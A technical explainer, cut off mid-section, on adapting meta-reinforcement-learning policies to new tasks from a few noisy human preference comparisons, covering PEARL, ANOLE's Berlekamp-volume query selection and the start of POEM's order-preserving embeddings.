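# Adapting a reinforcement learning policy to a new task from a few human preferences

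## The problem: a new task known only through comparisons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. (Many algorithms give later rewards slightly less weight, using a discount factor γ just below 1.) The goal is to find a policy with the highest possible expected return.

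Learning a task from scratch is slow. Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* that a neural network policy often needs millions of interactions to learn a single task, even though many tasks overlap. Screwing a cap on a bottle and turning a doorknob, for example, both involve grasping something and rotating the wrist. Meta-reinforcement learning tries to exploit this overlap. The tasks come from one family, formally a probability distribution over tasks. In the first phase, meta-training, the agent practises on many tasks from the family. In the short second phase, adaptation, it has to do well on a task it has never practised on, after very little experience.

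An agent usually infers a new task from its rewards. This assumes that rewards are available, which is convenient in a simulator but unrealistic in most other settings. The owner of a household robot cannot score every fraction of a second of its movement, but she can watch two short clips and choose the one closer to what she wants. Preference-based adaptation replaces the missing rewards with a handful of these comparisons.

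### Where the standard methods use the reward

Each of the three standard ways to adapt a policy using observed rewards has an identifiable step that fails without them.

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced, looks for a good starting point. Let θ be the weights of the policy. For a training task $i$ the agent runs its current policy a few times and computes the loss $L_i(\theta)$, which is simply minus the expected return under that task's reward $R_i$. It takes a gradient step,

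$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta),$$

runs the adapted policy, and then changes the starting point so that the adapted policies do better across all the training tasks:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta_i').$$

On a new task, only the first step remains. That step requires the reward, because without $R_i$ there is no loss to differentiate. Each further step also needs new trajectories and their rewards, with 20 trajectories per step in most of Finn and colleagues' locomotion experiments.

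Rakelly and colleagues keep the weights fixed during adaptation. Their algorithm, PEARL, instead gives the policy an extra input, a short vector $z$ that represents the task and is called the task embedding. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, calls PEARL a landmark. A second network, the encoder, reads the transitions the agent has collected so far. Each transition is a tuple $(s, a, r, s')$ of state, action, reward and next state, and from each one the encoder produces a Gaussian distribution over $z$. The product of these distributions is the agent's current belief about the task. On a new task, the agent draws a $z$ from its prior belief, acts for a whole episode as if that guess were right, updates the belief with what happened, and draws again. If all tasks share the same physics, they differ only in how $r$ relates to the other entries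 of the tuple, so an encoder that reads only $(s, a, s')$ gets no information about the task.

PEARL trains its policy with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that turns up again in much of the work on preferences. It keeps past transitions in a replay buffer and trains two networks on them. The critic $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and learns by shrinking the squared error

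$$\big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \bar V(s')\big)^2,$$

where $\bar V(s')$ is the critic's own slowly updated estimate of what the next state is worth. The actor, which is the policy, minimises $\lambda \log \pi(a|s) - Q(s,a)$ on average: it moves towards actions the critic rates highly, while the first term keeps it from settling on one action too early. Because the buffer lets the algorithm use old experience again and again, it needs far fewer interactions than methods that learn only from the latest runs. Rakelly and colleagues report that PEARL needed 20 to 100 times fewer samples in meta-training than earlier methods.

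The third route uses a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to continue a record of the agent's experience as if it were text. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main methods. Algorithm Distillation trains the transformer on the learning histories of ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms, whose trajectories improve over time, so the transformer learns to continue the improvement. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer is given a state and a set of transitions from the task, and learns to predict the best action in that state. Neither method changes the network for a new task; the data about the task go in as input, called the context. But the transitions in the context include rewards, so this route fails for the same reason as PEARL.

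### The preference setting

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, give the problem a formal statement. A task $\mathcal{T}$ is a decision process $\langle S, A, P, R_{\mathcal{T}} \rangle$ with states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. The first three are the same for every task in the family and only $R_{\mathcal{T}}$ differs. During meta-training the agent sees rewards as usual. On the new task it sees none. Instead it may put $K$ preference queries to an oracle, meaning whoever or whatever answers. A query consists of two trajectories, bare sequences of states and actions, and the oracle names the better one. (If the two are equally good, either answer counts as valid.) After $K$ answers the agent commits to a policy π, and its score is

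$$J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_{\mathcal{T}}(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

the true return, which the agent itself never observes. A good method reaches a high score with a small $K$, and keeps it when some of the answers are wrong.

Other groups define the problem differently. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) also let the transition probabilities vary between tasks. Dong and colleagues withhold rewards from the learner during meta-training too.

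In most of the experiments, the oracle is a program that computes the true return of both trajectories, which the agent cannot see, and prefers the trajectory with the higher return. To imitate human mistakes, Ren and colleagues flip each answer at random with a fixed probability, 20% in their main experiments, where the agent has ten queries. A simulated oracle needs no human labelers, so researchers can repeat experiments freely, but how closely it matches human feedback depends on the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compared human and simulated answers on simulated robots and found that human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful. On one four-legged robot, though, human answers were more useful, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

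To learn anything from comparisons, a method needs some assumption about how answers depend on rewards. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. It works like the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who wins. Take two short pieces of trajectory, called segments, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be the sums of rewards along them. Then

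$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{G_1}}{e^{G_1} + e^{G_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G_1 - G_2)}}.$$

A reward model is a network $\hat r(s,a)$ that stands in for the unknown reward. Training adjusts $\hat r$ to minimise the cross-entropy between the preference probabilities computed from it and the recorded answers. This is ordinary two-class classification, although the result is a reward function.

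The formula contains only the difference $G_1 - G_2$. If both segments have $H$ steps, adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step changes both sums by $Hc$ and leaves the difference the same, so no number of answers can reveal $c$. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescale their learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread. The missing constant is harmless when episodes have a fixed length, because it changes every policy's return equally. But it can change which policy is best when an episode can end early. A robot that receives a positive constant at every step has a reason to stay on its feet, and one that receives a penalty at every step may do best by falling over at once. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks, but they did so because the ending itself gives the agent information about the task.

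Multiplying all rewards by ten does not change the answers of an oracle that never errs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it makes the answers much more certain, so the size of the fitted rewards partly reflects how consistent the person is. The model also assumes that mistakes vanish as the difference in reward grows, but a tired rater can press the wrong button on an easy question. Christiano and colleagues allow for this by assuming that 10% of answers are chosen uniformly at random, which keeps the error rate from falling below 5%. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, fits its reward models with the unmodified Bradley-Terry formula and warns that ignoring a teacher's particular biases could lead to poor inferences.

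### A runner with an unknown target speed

A small example makes these points concrete. It adapts one of the test problems of Finn and colleagues, in which a simulated two-legged runner must hold a target speed that differs from task to task. Suppose the target $v^*$ lies somewhere between 0 and 4 metres per second, and that the reward at each step is

$$r = -|v - v^*|,$$

where $v$ is the runner's current speed. After meta-training the agent can run at any speed in the range. It lacks one number.

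The agent shows the oracle two segments of equal length, one at a steady 1 m/s and one at a steady 3 m/s. The oracle prefers the slower one. If the answer is correct, $v^*$ is closer to 1 than to 3, so it lies below 2 m/s, which rules out half the range. In general, if the oracle correctly prefers a slower speed $a$ to a faster speed $b$, then $v^*$ is below the midpoint $(a+b)/2$. Comparing 0.5 and 1.5 m/s next would test whether $v^*$ lies below 1 m/s.

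Under the Bradley-Terry model, a wrong answer becomes less likely as the difference in total reward between the two segments grows. If $v^*$ is 1.5, the slow segment loses 0.5 at each step and the fast one loses 1.5, a difference of 1. The probability of a correct answer is then 73% for segments of one step, while for segments of ten steps the difference is 10 and a mistake is very unlikely. If $v^*$ is 1.9, close to the midpoint, the difference shrinks to 0.2 per step, and the probability of a correct answer is 55% for one step and 88% for ten. By contrast, an oracle that flips one answer in five regardless of the difference is equally unreliable on easy and close comparisons.

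The agent in this example may also never learn the exact reward function, and it doesn't need to. A reward of $10 - |v - v^*|$ would produce the same answers. So would $-(v - v^*)^2$, as long as the oracle makes no errors and every segment keeps a steady speed. Only segments with changing speed can distinguish these two rewards. If $v^*$ is 2 m/s, a runner that spends half its time at 2 m/s and half at 4 m/s scores higher than one at a steady 3.2 m/s under the absolute difference, but lower under the squared difference. This doesn't matter for an agent that can hold $v^*$ exactly, because both rewards call for the same behaviour.

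### Learning one task at a time

Preference learning was applied to single tasks before it was used in meta-learning. Christiano and colleagues made it work with deep networks. Their system runs three processes in parallel. The policy acts and improves on the rewards that a reward model predicts, the system picks pairs of segments from the policy's behaviour and shows them to a person as clips of one or two seconds to compare, and the reward model trains on all the answers so far. With 700 human answers per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robots. Results on Atari games were mixed, using 5,500 answers per game.

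They also tried asking all the questions at the start, but this worked badly. The reward model is then trained only on the clumsy behaviour of an early policy, and as the policy improves, it soon reaches situations that the answers don't cover. In the game of Pong, one such agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) makes learning from comparisons more efficient with two changes. First, the agent explores by itself before it asks any questions. It earns an artificial reward for reaching states far from those it has already seen, so even the first clips show behaviour worth judging. Second, PEBBLE replaces the less sample-efficient algorithms of 2017 with soft actor-critic. The rewards stored in soft actor-critic's replay buffer become outdated whenever the reward model changes, so PEBBLE recomputes all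 of them after each update. With 1,400 simulated answers, it matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. Some narrow skills needed far fewer answers. A one-legged robot learned a backflip from 50 answers given by one of the researchers.

The number of queries becomes impractical for manipulation tasks. According to Hejna and Sadigh, PEBBLE needs 25,000 queries to learn to open a drawer, and up to 50,000 for some other tasks with a robot arm. The raters employed by Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per answer. At that pace, the drawer task alone would take 21 to 35 hours of uninterrupted judging.

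In the runner example, this is because an agent that learns the task in isolation has no prior information that a target speed matters. Its reward model starts from random weights and takes every joint angle and velocity as input. The person's answers, which carry at most one bit each, have to teach it both which inputs matter and what values they should have. The reward model must also be accurate in states the policy has not yet reached, or the policy will learn to exploit its errors. In tasks with stages, the person cannot judge the second stage, such as where to put a block, until the robot has mastered the first and can grasp the block. All of this must be repeated for each new task. Meta-training is supposed to do most of this learning in advance, so that the answers only have to settle what is specific to the new task.

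### The test tasks

Most of the evidence comes from two collections of tasks, which differ greatly in how much remains to be learned about a new task. One collection uses simulated legged robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, including the half-cheetah, a flat two-legged runner, and the ant, which has four legs. Ren and colleagues list four families of tasks: running forwards or backwards (Fwd-Back), at a random target speed (Rand-Vel), in a random direction (Rand-Dir), or to a random place (Rand-Goal). Tasks within each family differ in very few values. A place takes two coordinates, a speed or a direction takes one number, and forwards or backwards is a single bit, which one correct answer to a well-chosen question settles.

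In Meta-World, the other collection, a simulated robot arm opens doors and drawers, closes windows and pushes blocks. Changing a few numbers does not turn the door task into the window task, because the objects differ and move differently when the arm touches them. This is why Hejna and Sadigh need a definition that allows the dynamics to vary. Success with ten answers on the cheetah is therefore only weak evidence that ten would be enough for the drawer task.

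### What the answers should change

Researchers agree that the new task's rewards are unavailable and that meta-training should make up for their absence. They disagree about where in the agent to use the few comparisons. Ren and colleagues use them to choose among task embeddings learned during meta-training, keeping the candidate that best fits the comparisons. Hejna and Sadigh adjust a reward model already trained on other tasks, then train a policy on it. Dong and colleagues change no weights and give the comparisons to a transformer as context. A fourth approach starts from a model that was trained without rewards and can already produce many behaviours, and uses the comparisons to fit the small vector that controls which behaviour it produces.

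## Finding the task by elimination when some answers are wrong

After successful meta-training, the agent has a single policy that takes a task embedding $z$ as an extra input. A simulated runner, for example, might jog at 1 m/s with one value of $z$ and sprint with another. If the new task comes from the same family, some value of $z$ should already produce the behaviour the person wants, so the agent only has to find that value. Ren and colleagues based their method, ANOLE (Adaptation with Noisy OracLE), on this observation. It works like a game of twenty questions in which some of the answers are false.

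PEARL also looks for the right embedding, but its encoder needs rewards. As a baseline, Ren and colleagues trained an encoder to read comparisons instead. They had reason to doubt it would work, because other researchers had found that such encoders struggle when informative rewards are rare, and a comparison provides even less information. ANOLE therefore checks a fixed list of candidate embeddings against the answers instead of using an encoder, and keeps the one that fits best.

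### Scoring the candidates

ANOLE's meta-training is mostly the same as PEARL's, but ANOLE has no encoder to produce the embeddings of the training tasks. Instead, each training task $i$ has its own Gaussian distribution over the embedding $z$, a vector of five numbers. Gradient descent adjusts each Gaussian's mean and spread along with the network weights. A penalty pulls all the Gaussians towards the standard normal distribution, which keeps the space of embeddings compact.

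The new component is a preference predictor. It uses a network $g(s,a;z)$ that scores each state and action for the task $z$ represents, like a reward model with $z as an extra input. The predictor sums these scores over each segment and uses the sums in place of summed rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula. The result is $f(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2; z)$, the predicted probability that the first segment is preferred.

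Training the predictor requires no human labels, because rewards are still available during meta-training. ANOLE takes two 64-step segments from the replay buffer and computes which has the higher return under a training task's reward function. It then trains the predictor to choose that segment when given the task's embedding. After meta-training, the predictor can estimate, for any $z$, which of two segments a person would prefer if $z$ were her task.

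Adaptation to a new task then takes four steps:

1. Draw $M$ embeddings at random from the Gaussians of the training tasks. These are the candidates.
2. Choose two segments from the replay buffer and ask the oracle which is better.
3. For each candidate, compare the oracle's answer with the predictor's. If they differ, add one to that candidate's count of mismatches.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the oracle has given $K$ answers, then return the candidate with the fewest mismatches.

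In symbols, let $Q_k$ be the set of the first $k$ answers, each written with the preferred segment first. The number of mismatches of candidate $z$ is

$$E(z; Q_k) = \sum_{(\sigma \succ \sigma') \in Q_k} \mathbf{1}\big[f(\sigma \succ \sigma'; z) < f(\sigma' \succ \sigma; z)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Only the direction of the prediction matters. A candidate for which the predictor was 51% sure of the wrong answer gets the same single mismatch as one for which it was 99% sure.

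The agent never acts in the environment during this procedure. The segments come from meta-training and no network weights change, so adaptation requires little beyond the person's $K$ answers. This works only if the environment still behaves as it did during meta-training. Ren and colleagues draw candidates only from the training Gaussians because the policy was trained only with embeddings from those regions, and its behaviour with others is unpredictable.

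### Twenty questions with a liar

If the oracle never erred, choosing queries in step 2 would be easy. The agent could pick a pair of segments for which half the candidates predict one answer and half the other, discard the half that the oracle's answer contradicts, and repeat. But a single wrong answer would make the agent permanently discard the true task.

Mathematicians know this problem as the Rényi-Ulam game. *Searching games with errors* (Pelc, 2002) traces it to two apparently independent inventors. In 1961 Alfréd Rényi described a guessing game in which a given percentage of the answers are wrong. Stanisław Ulam later posed a similar puzzle in his autobiography. One player thinks of a number between one and a million, and another can find it with twenty yes-or-no questions if every answer is true. Ulam asked how many questions it takes if the first player may lie once or twice.

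A cautious player could ask every question twice, and a third time if the two answers disagree. With one lie allowed, that takes up to 41 questions. Well-chosen questions can make up for a lie with far fewer questions than repetition. According to Pelc, the best strategy needs 25 questions with one lie allowed and 29 with two.

The tools for solving this game arose from its close relation to error-correcting codes. Pelc gives the example of a spacecraft whose weak transmitter means noise may corrupt its messages to Earth, while signals from Earth arrive intact. In preference-based adaptation, the person is in the spacecraft's position, since the agent's queries reach her unchanged but some of her answers are wrong.

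The preference predictor turns a comparison between two segments into a question like those in the original game, where the player asks whether the unknown object belongs to some subset, such as the numbers up to half a million. For any two segments, the predictor splits the candidate tasks into those for which the first segment should win and those for which the second should. When the oracle prefers the first segment, it is in effect answering that the task is in the first group. The agent has less freedom than the player, because it can only ask about subsets that some pair of segments separates.

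For the runner with an unknown target speed, comparing two steady speeds can only test whether the target is below their midpoint. This restriction need not add many questions. Pelc reports that Ulam's puzzle with one lie still takes 25 questions when every question has the form "is the number less than $a$?".

### Berlekamp's volume

To choose good questions, the agent needs to measure how much uncertainty remains. When answers can be wrong, the number of candidates is a poor measure, because a candidate that conflicts with one answer may still be the true task but is less plausible than a candidate that conflicts with none. Elwyn Berlekamp proposed a better measure in 1968 while studying communication over noisy channels.

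Suppose that the agent will ask $K$ questions in total and that at most $K_E$ of the answers are wrong. After $k$ answers, a candidate $z$ has $E(z;Q_k)$ mismatches. If $z$ is the true task and the predictor is accurate, every mismatch is an error by the oracle. The oracle can then make at most $K_E - E(z;Q_k)$ further errors in its remaining $K-k$ answers. The volume of $z$ is the number of ways to place these errors:

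$$\mathrm{vol}_z(Q_k) = \sum_{\ell=0}^{K_E - E(z;Q_k)} \binom{K-k}{\ell}.$$

The binomial coefficient $\binom{K-k}{\ell}$ counts the ways to choose which $\ell$ of the remaining answers are wrong. A candidate with more than $K_E$ mismatches has an empty sum, so its volume is zero. Berlekamp's volume $V(Q_k)$ is the sum of $\mathrm{vol}_z(Q_k)$ over all candidates. It counts the combinations of a candidate and a pattern of future errors that the rules still allow.

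Ren and colleagues published the same definition, except that theirs counts mismatches only up to answer $k-1$ instead of $k$. That must be a misprint, because the volume after an answer would then not depend on the answer, and all queries would look equally good. The proof in their supplement and Pelc's version of the definition both use the count after answer $k$.

The volume is useful because of a conservation law. Before the agent asks query $k$, the volume is $V(Q_{k-1})$. The oracle may prefer either segment, and each answer would leave a different volume. The two always add up to the old one:

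$$V(Q_{k-1}) = V\big(Q_k^{1 \succ 2}\big) + V\big(Q_k^{2 \succ 1}\big).$$

The proof looks at one candidate at a time. Let $n$ be the number of questions left before the query and $m$ the number of errors the oracle could still make if this candidate were the true task. The candidate's volume is

$$S(n,m) = \sum_{\ell=0}^{m} \binom{n}{\ell}.$$

One of the two possible answers agrees with the predictor and the other contradicts it. After the answer that agrees, the candidate has $n-1$ questions left and still $m$ errors, so its volume is $S(n-1,m)$. After the answer that contradicts the predictor, the candidate has lost one error, and its volume is $S(n-1,m-1)$. Pascal's rule states that

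$$\binom{n}{\ell} = \binom{n-1}{\ell} + \binom{n-1}{\ell-1}.$$

Adding this up for all $\ell$ from 0 to $m$ gives

$$S(n,m) = S(n-1,m) + S(n-1,m-1).$$

So each candidate divides its volume between the two possible answers without losing any of it. Summing over the candidates proves the law.

A query therefore cannot change the total, only the way it divides between the two answers. If the division is uneven, an unlucky answer can leave the agent with the larger part. The safest query is the one whose larger part is as small as possible:

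$$\min_{\sigma_1, \sigma_2} \; \max\Big\{ V\big(Q_k^{1 \succ 2}\big),\; V\big(Q_k^{2 \succ 1}\big) \Big\}.$$

This is binary search again, except that it halves the volume instead of the number of candidates. The replay buffer holds too many pairs of segments to check, so ANOLE draws 100 pairs at random for each query and uses the best one.

### Four corners and one wrong answer

For example, a four-legged robot stands in a square field, and its goal is one of the four corners, at $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$. At each step, its reward is minus its distance to the goal. The agent can ask a person to compare two segments, each showing the robot waiting at a spot the agent chooses. A correct answer picks the segment with the spot closer to the goal. The agent can ask five questions, and at most one answer will be wrong. The true goal is the north-west corner.

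At the start, each candidate has a volume of $S(5,1) = 1 + 5 = 6$, because the oracle may make no error or one error in any of five places. The four candidates have a total volume of 24.

The agent first compares a robot waiting at the middle of the eastern edge with one at the middle of the western edge. The correct answer is west, but the oracle makes its one mistake and answers east. The two eastern corners have no mismatches and a volume of $S(4,1) = 5$ each, while the two western corners have one mismatch and a volume of $S(4,0) = 1$ each. The total volume is 12, half of 24.

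The table follows the search from there. It gives each corner's mismatches and the total volume.

| Answer | NE | NW | SE | SW | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any question | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| 1. East, not west (wrong) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| 2. North, not south | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 3. Centre, not north-east corner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4. West, not east | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

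Plain elimination discards both western corners after the first answer and the south-east corner after the second. Only the north-east corner is left, so the search ends with the wrong goal and has no way to recover.

The volume rule leads to a different third question. After two answers the north-east corner has no mismatches, and the north-west and south-east corners are still possible with one each. To separate the north-east corner from the other two, the agent compares a robot at that corner with a robot at the centre of the field. The robot at the corner is closer to the goal only if the goal is the north-east corner. The oracle correctly prefers the centre, which gives the north-east corner its first mismatch. Three corners now have one mismatch each, and the oracle can make no more errors, so ordinary elimination is safe from here on. The fourth answer happens to leave only one possible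 corner. If the oracle had preferred east again, the agent would have needed its fifth question to choose between the two eastern corners.

If the oracle had preferred the north-east corner in the third question, the volume would also have been 3, but only that corner would have remained possible. The volume can exceed the number of tasks left because it counts, for each task, the possible errors in the remaining answers. For this corner, there would have been $S(2,1) = 3$ possibilities: no error, an error in the fourth answer, or an error in the fifth.

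### How far the guarantee reaches

After the last answer, each candidate with at most $K_E$ mismatches has a volume of 1 and every other candidate has a volume of 0. To be certain of the task, the agent needs a final total of 1. In the worst case each answer leaves at least half of the volume, as *On the Rényi-Ulam Game with Restricted Size Queries* (2021) also explains in its account of the lower bound. A search that always succeeds is therefore possible only if the initial volume is no more than $2^K$:

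$$M \cdot S(K, K_E) \le 2^K.$$

In the four-corner example with five questions, the inequality is $24 \le 32$. With four questions, the initial volume would be $4 \times 5 = 20$, which is more than 16, so five questions is the minimum.

Ren and colleagues use this inequality to decide how many candidates to draw. With ten queries and up to two errors allowed, each candidate starts with a volume of $1 + 10 + 45 = 56$. Since $1024/56 \approx 18.3$, ANOLE draws 18 candidates.

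Meeting the bound does not guarantee success, because an even split may not exist. Pelc mentions that with four candidates and two lies, the bound allows seven questions but the best strategy needs eight. *The Rényi-Ulam Pathological Liar Game with a Fixed Number of Lies* (Ellis, Ponomarenko and Yan, 2004) gives an example that is easy to check. Four questions are left, one lie is allowed, three candidates have no mismatches, and a fourth candidate has one. The volume is $3 \times 5 + 1 = 16$, which four even splits would reduce to exactly 1. But the best possible question leaves a volume of 7 after one answer and 9 after the other, and the remaining three questions can handle at most 8.

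ANOLE is further from the ideal than a player in the original game, since it chooses from only 100 random pairs and its predictor also makes mistakes. The true task is also unlikely to match any of the 18 random draws exactly, so in practice ANOLE searches for the best approximation. At the end, it returns the candidate with the fewest mismatches, whether or not the volume has reached 1.

### Ten answers, one in five of them wrong

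Ren and colleagues tested ANOLE on six task families in MuJoCo: Fwd-Back and Rand-Vel with the half-cheetah, Rand-Vel with a two-legged walker, and Fwd-Back, Rand-Dir and Rand-Goal with the ant. The agent had its ten queries for each new task, and 20% of the answers were flipped. The researchers averaged the results over eight runs with different random initialisations.

They compared ANOLE with four alternatives. Two of them share its meta-training and differ only in how they choose queries:

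- **Random queries** come from the replay buffer without any selection.
- **Greedy binary search** looks for a pair of segments that evenly splits the candidates without a mismatch, and ignores all the others when it chooses a query. This is gentler than the plain elimination in the corner example, because a candidate with a mismatch can still win the final count. But the remaining queries do nothing to test that candidate on purpose.

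The other two modify PEARL's encoder into a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time. It takes a pair of trajectories, with the preferred one first, and outputs a Gaussian over $z$. As in ordinary PEARL, the Gaussians from all the answers combine into one belief about the task. The queries are random pairs from the buffer. One version trains the encoder only on correct comparisons, and the other flips 20% of the training comparisons so that the encoder can learn to account for errors.

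ANOLE clearly outperformed greedy search and random queries. Ren and colleagues attribute this to Berlekamp's volume, the only difference between the three methods. Even with random queries, counting mismatches worked better than either version of PEARL's encoder. When the researchers plotted performance after each answer, they found that the encoders extracted little about the task from the comparisons.

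The result for random queries shows that much of ANOLE's lead over PEARL does not come from how it chooses queries. Ren and colleagues suggest that PEARL's encoder cannot translate a binary answer into information about the task. One plausible reason is that the encoder's problem is harder than the predictor's. The predictor is given a task and two segments, and usually only one answer is correct. The encoder has to infer the task from an answer, and about half of all tasks may fit. For the runner, a preference for 1 m/s over 3 m/s means that the target could be anywhere below 2 m/s, a range that a Gaussian represents poorly because it has a single peak.

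The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to PEARL. Ren and colleagues kept the hyperparameters (settings such as learning rates) that PEARL's developers had chosen for observed rewards, and for two of the six families they borrowed settings from a similar family. A better-tuned encoder might have performed better. The comparison between ANOLE, greedy search and random queries is more convincing because all three use the same trained policy and predictor.

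These results are from 2022 and compare ANOLE with simple baselines built for that comparison. Xu and Zhu have since proposed another method for the same setting in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Adaptation from Human Feedback via Preference-Order-Preserving Task Embedding* (2025).

Ren and colleagues also varied the error rate. Without errors, greedy search did about as well as ANOLE, as the theory would predict. If greedy search starts with the same 18 candidates, five correct answers that split them evenly are enough to single one out, and the agent has ten. ANOLE's lead over the baselines grew as the error rate rose to 10%, 20% and 30%. Berlekamp's volume reduces the damage from wrong answers but doesn't remove it, since ANOLE also lost performance when the oracle made errors, though much less than greedy search did.

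Another experiment replaced the rewards in the policy's meta-training with scores from the preference predictor, which was trained on comparisons. ANOLE still clearly outperformed the PEARL baselines, even though those were trained on the true rewards. So the method can work without numerical rewards even in meta-training, if many comparisons are available there.

### When the oracle makes more than two errors

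The theory behind ANOLE assumes a fixed limit on the number of errors, but the simulated oracle flips each answer independently, so its errors have no such limit. The oracle therefore follows Rényi's version of the game, although Berlekamp's volume was designed for Ulam's. Ren and colleagues chose independent errors to imitate human mistakes more realistically.

With an error rate of 20%, the oracle averages two errors in ten answers, which is ANOLE's allowance. The probabilities of zero, one and two errors are 10.7%, 26.8% and 30.2%, so about 32% of ten-answer runs contain more than two. At an error rate of 30%, the share is 62%. In these runs, the assumption behind the volume is false. Once the true task has three mismatches, its volume is zero and the agent stops considering it when choosing queries. Errors by the predictor also count toward the allowance. Raising the allowance to three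 would reduce the share of runs that exceed it from 32% to 12%, but would leave only five candidates, by the formula for the pool size.

ANOLE does not fail in all of these runs, because its last step remains sound. Suppose that the oracle errs with probability $\varepsilon$ on each answer, independently of the others, and that the predictor is accurate. If $z$ is the true task, the probability of the answers the agent received is

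$$\varepsilon^{E(z;Q_K)} (1-\varepsilon)^{K - E(z;Q_K)}.$$

For any $\varepsilon$ below one half, this is highest for the candidate with the fewest mismatches, so that candidate is the best guess whether the oracle made two errors or four. The agent does not need to know $\varepsilon$. With four errors instead of two, there is a higher chance that some wrong candidate has fewer mismatches than the right one.

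The fixed limit does affect the choice of queries. At an error rate of 20%, each mismatch makes a candidate four times less likely. Early in the search, the ratio between the volumes is close to this. After the first of ten answers, a candidate without a mismatch has a volume of 46 and a candidate with one has a volume of 10. But when one question is left, both have a volume of 2, although the first is still four times as likely. An agent that knew the error rate could choose its queries by these probabilities instead. Ren and colleagues did not include this simpler method among their baselines, so their experiments do not show whether Berlekamp's volume is better.

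The volume does have one advantage over a calculation that assumes independent errors. Its guarantee, where it applies, makes no assumption about when errors occur. Two wrong answers at the beginning, where they do the most damage to plain elimination, count the same as two at the end. The calculation can go wrong if a person makes several mistakes in a row before she understands what the clips show.

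Ren and colleagues also tried an oracle that follows the Bradley-Terry model, so that it errs mainly when two segments have similar returns. ANOLE, greedy search and random queries then performed about equally well. The segments usually differed so much that the oracle hardly ever made a mistake, so an error-tolerant method had little to correct. ANOLE's advantage in choosing queries depends on people making a fair number of mistakes on easy comparisons as well as close ones. In their small trial with human answers, the error rate was 6.2%, compared with 20% in the main experiment.

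## Learning a task space in which similarity predicts preference

ANOLE trains a separate network, the preference predictor, to infer what an answer implies about the task. Xu and Zhu's method, POEM (adaptation via Preference-Order-preserving EMbedding), instead builds the relation between answers and tasks into the embedding space.

PEARL's encoder did poorly when Ren and colleagues trained it to take comparisons as input. POEM's encoder instead maps a training task's data, including the rewards, to an embedding $z$. POEM constrains how the encoder arranges the tasks in the embedding space, so that the agent can later locate a new task from comparisons without encoding them.

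### The order-preserving property

Suppose a person wants task $A$ and watches two behaviours, one optimal for task $B$ and the other optimal for task $C$. Let $\pi_B$ and $\pi_C$ be the policies that produce them, and let $S(z,z')$ be a score for how similar two embeddings are. The embedding space is preference-order-preserving if, for any three tasks,

$$S(z_A, z_B) \ge S(z_A, z_C) \iff \pi_B \text{ does at least as well as } \pi_C \text{ on task } A.$$

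The tasks for a runner with an unknown target speed have such a space. The optimal policy for a target of $b$ metres per second runs at $b$, and it loses $|b-a|$ in reward at every step if the person's target is $a$. That person therefore prefers the policy for $b$ to the policy for $c$ when $b$ is closer to $a$. If the embedding is the target speed and $S(z,z') = -|z-z'|$, similarity predicts preference for every triple of tasks.

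An order-preserving space lets the agent learn about all the candidates from one answer. If the person prefers $\pi_B$ to $\pi_C$, the agent can rule out every candidate that is more similar to $C$ than to $B$. Ten questions are enough to find the right candidate among 1,024 if the answers are correct and each question splits the remaining candidates evenly. A knockout tournament, in which the person compares two behaviours and the loser drops out, would also find the right candidate, because no behaviour is better on task $A$ than $\pi_A$. But it would take 1,023 questions, because each answer would eliminate only one candidate.

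### Four losses

Meta-training fits the encoder together with two decoders, one for rewards and one for policies. Xu and Zhu combine four loss functions.

The **KL loss** uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The encoder outputs a distribution over $z$ for each task, and the loss penalises its divergence from the standard normal distribution $N(0,I)$. If the output is a Gaussian with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ in each coordinate, the penalty is

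$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\big).$$

This penalty keeps the embeddings in a known region, from which the agent can later draw candidates for an unknown task. If the penalty fell to zero, every task would have the same distribution and $z$ would carry no information about the task, so the other losses have to keep the distributions distinct.

The **reward reconstruction loss** trains the reward decoder to recover a task's true rewards from a vector $z_r$. The **policy loss** trains the policy decoder to recover the same task's optimal policy from a second vector, $z_\pi$. Both vectors presumably come from $z$ through the maps $f_r$ and $f_\pi$ in the convergence theorem.

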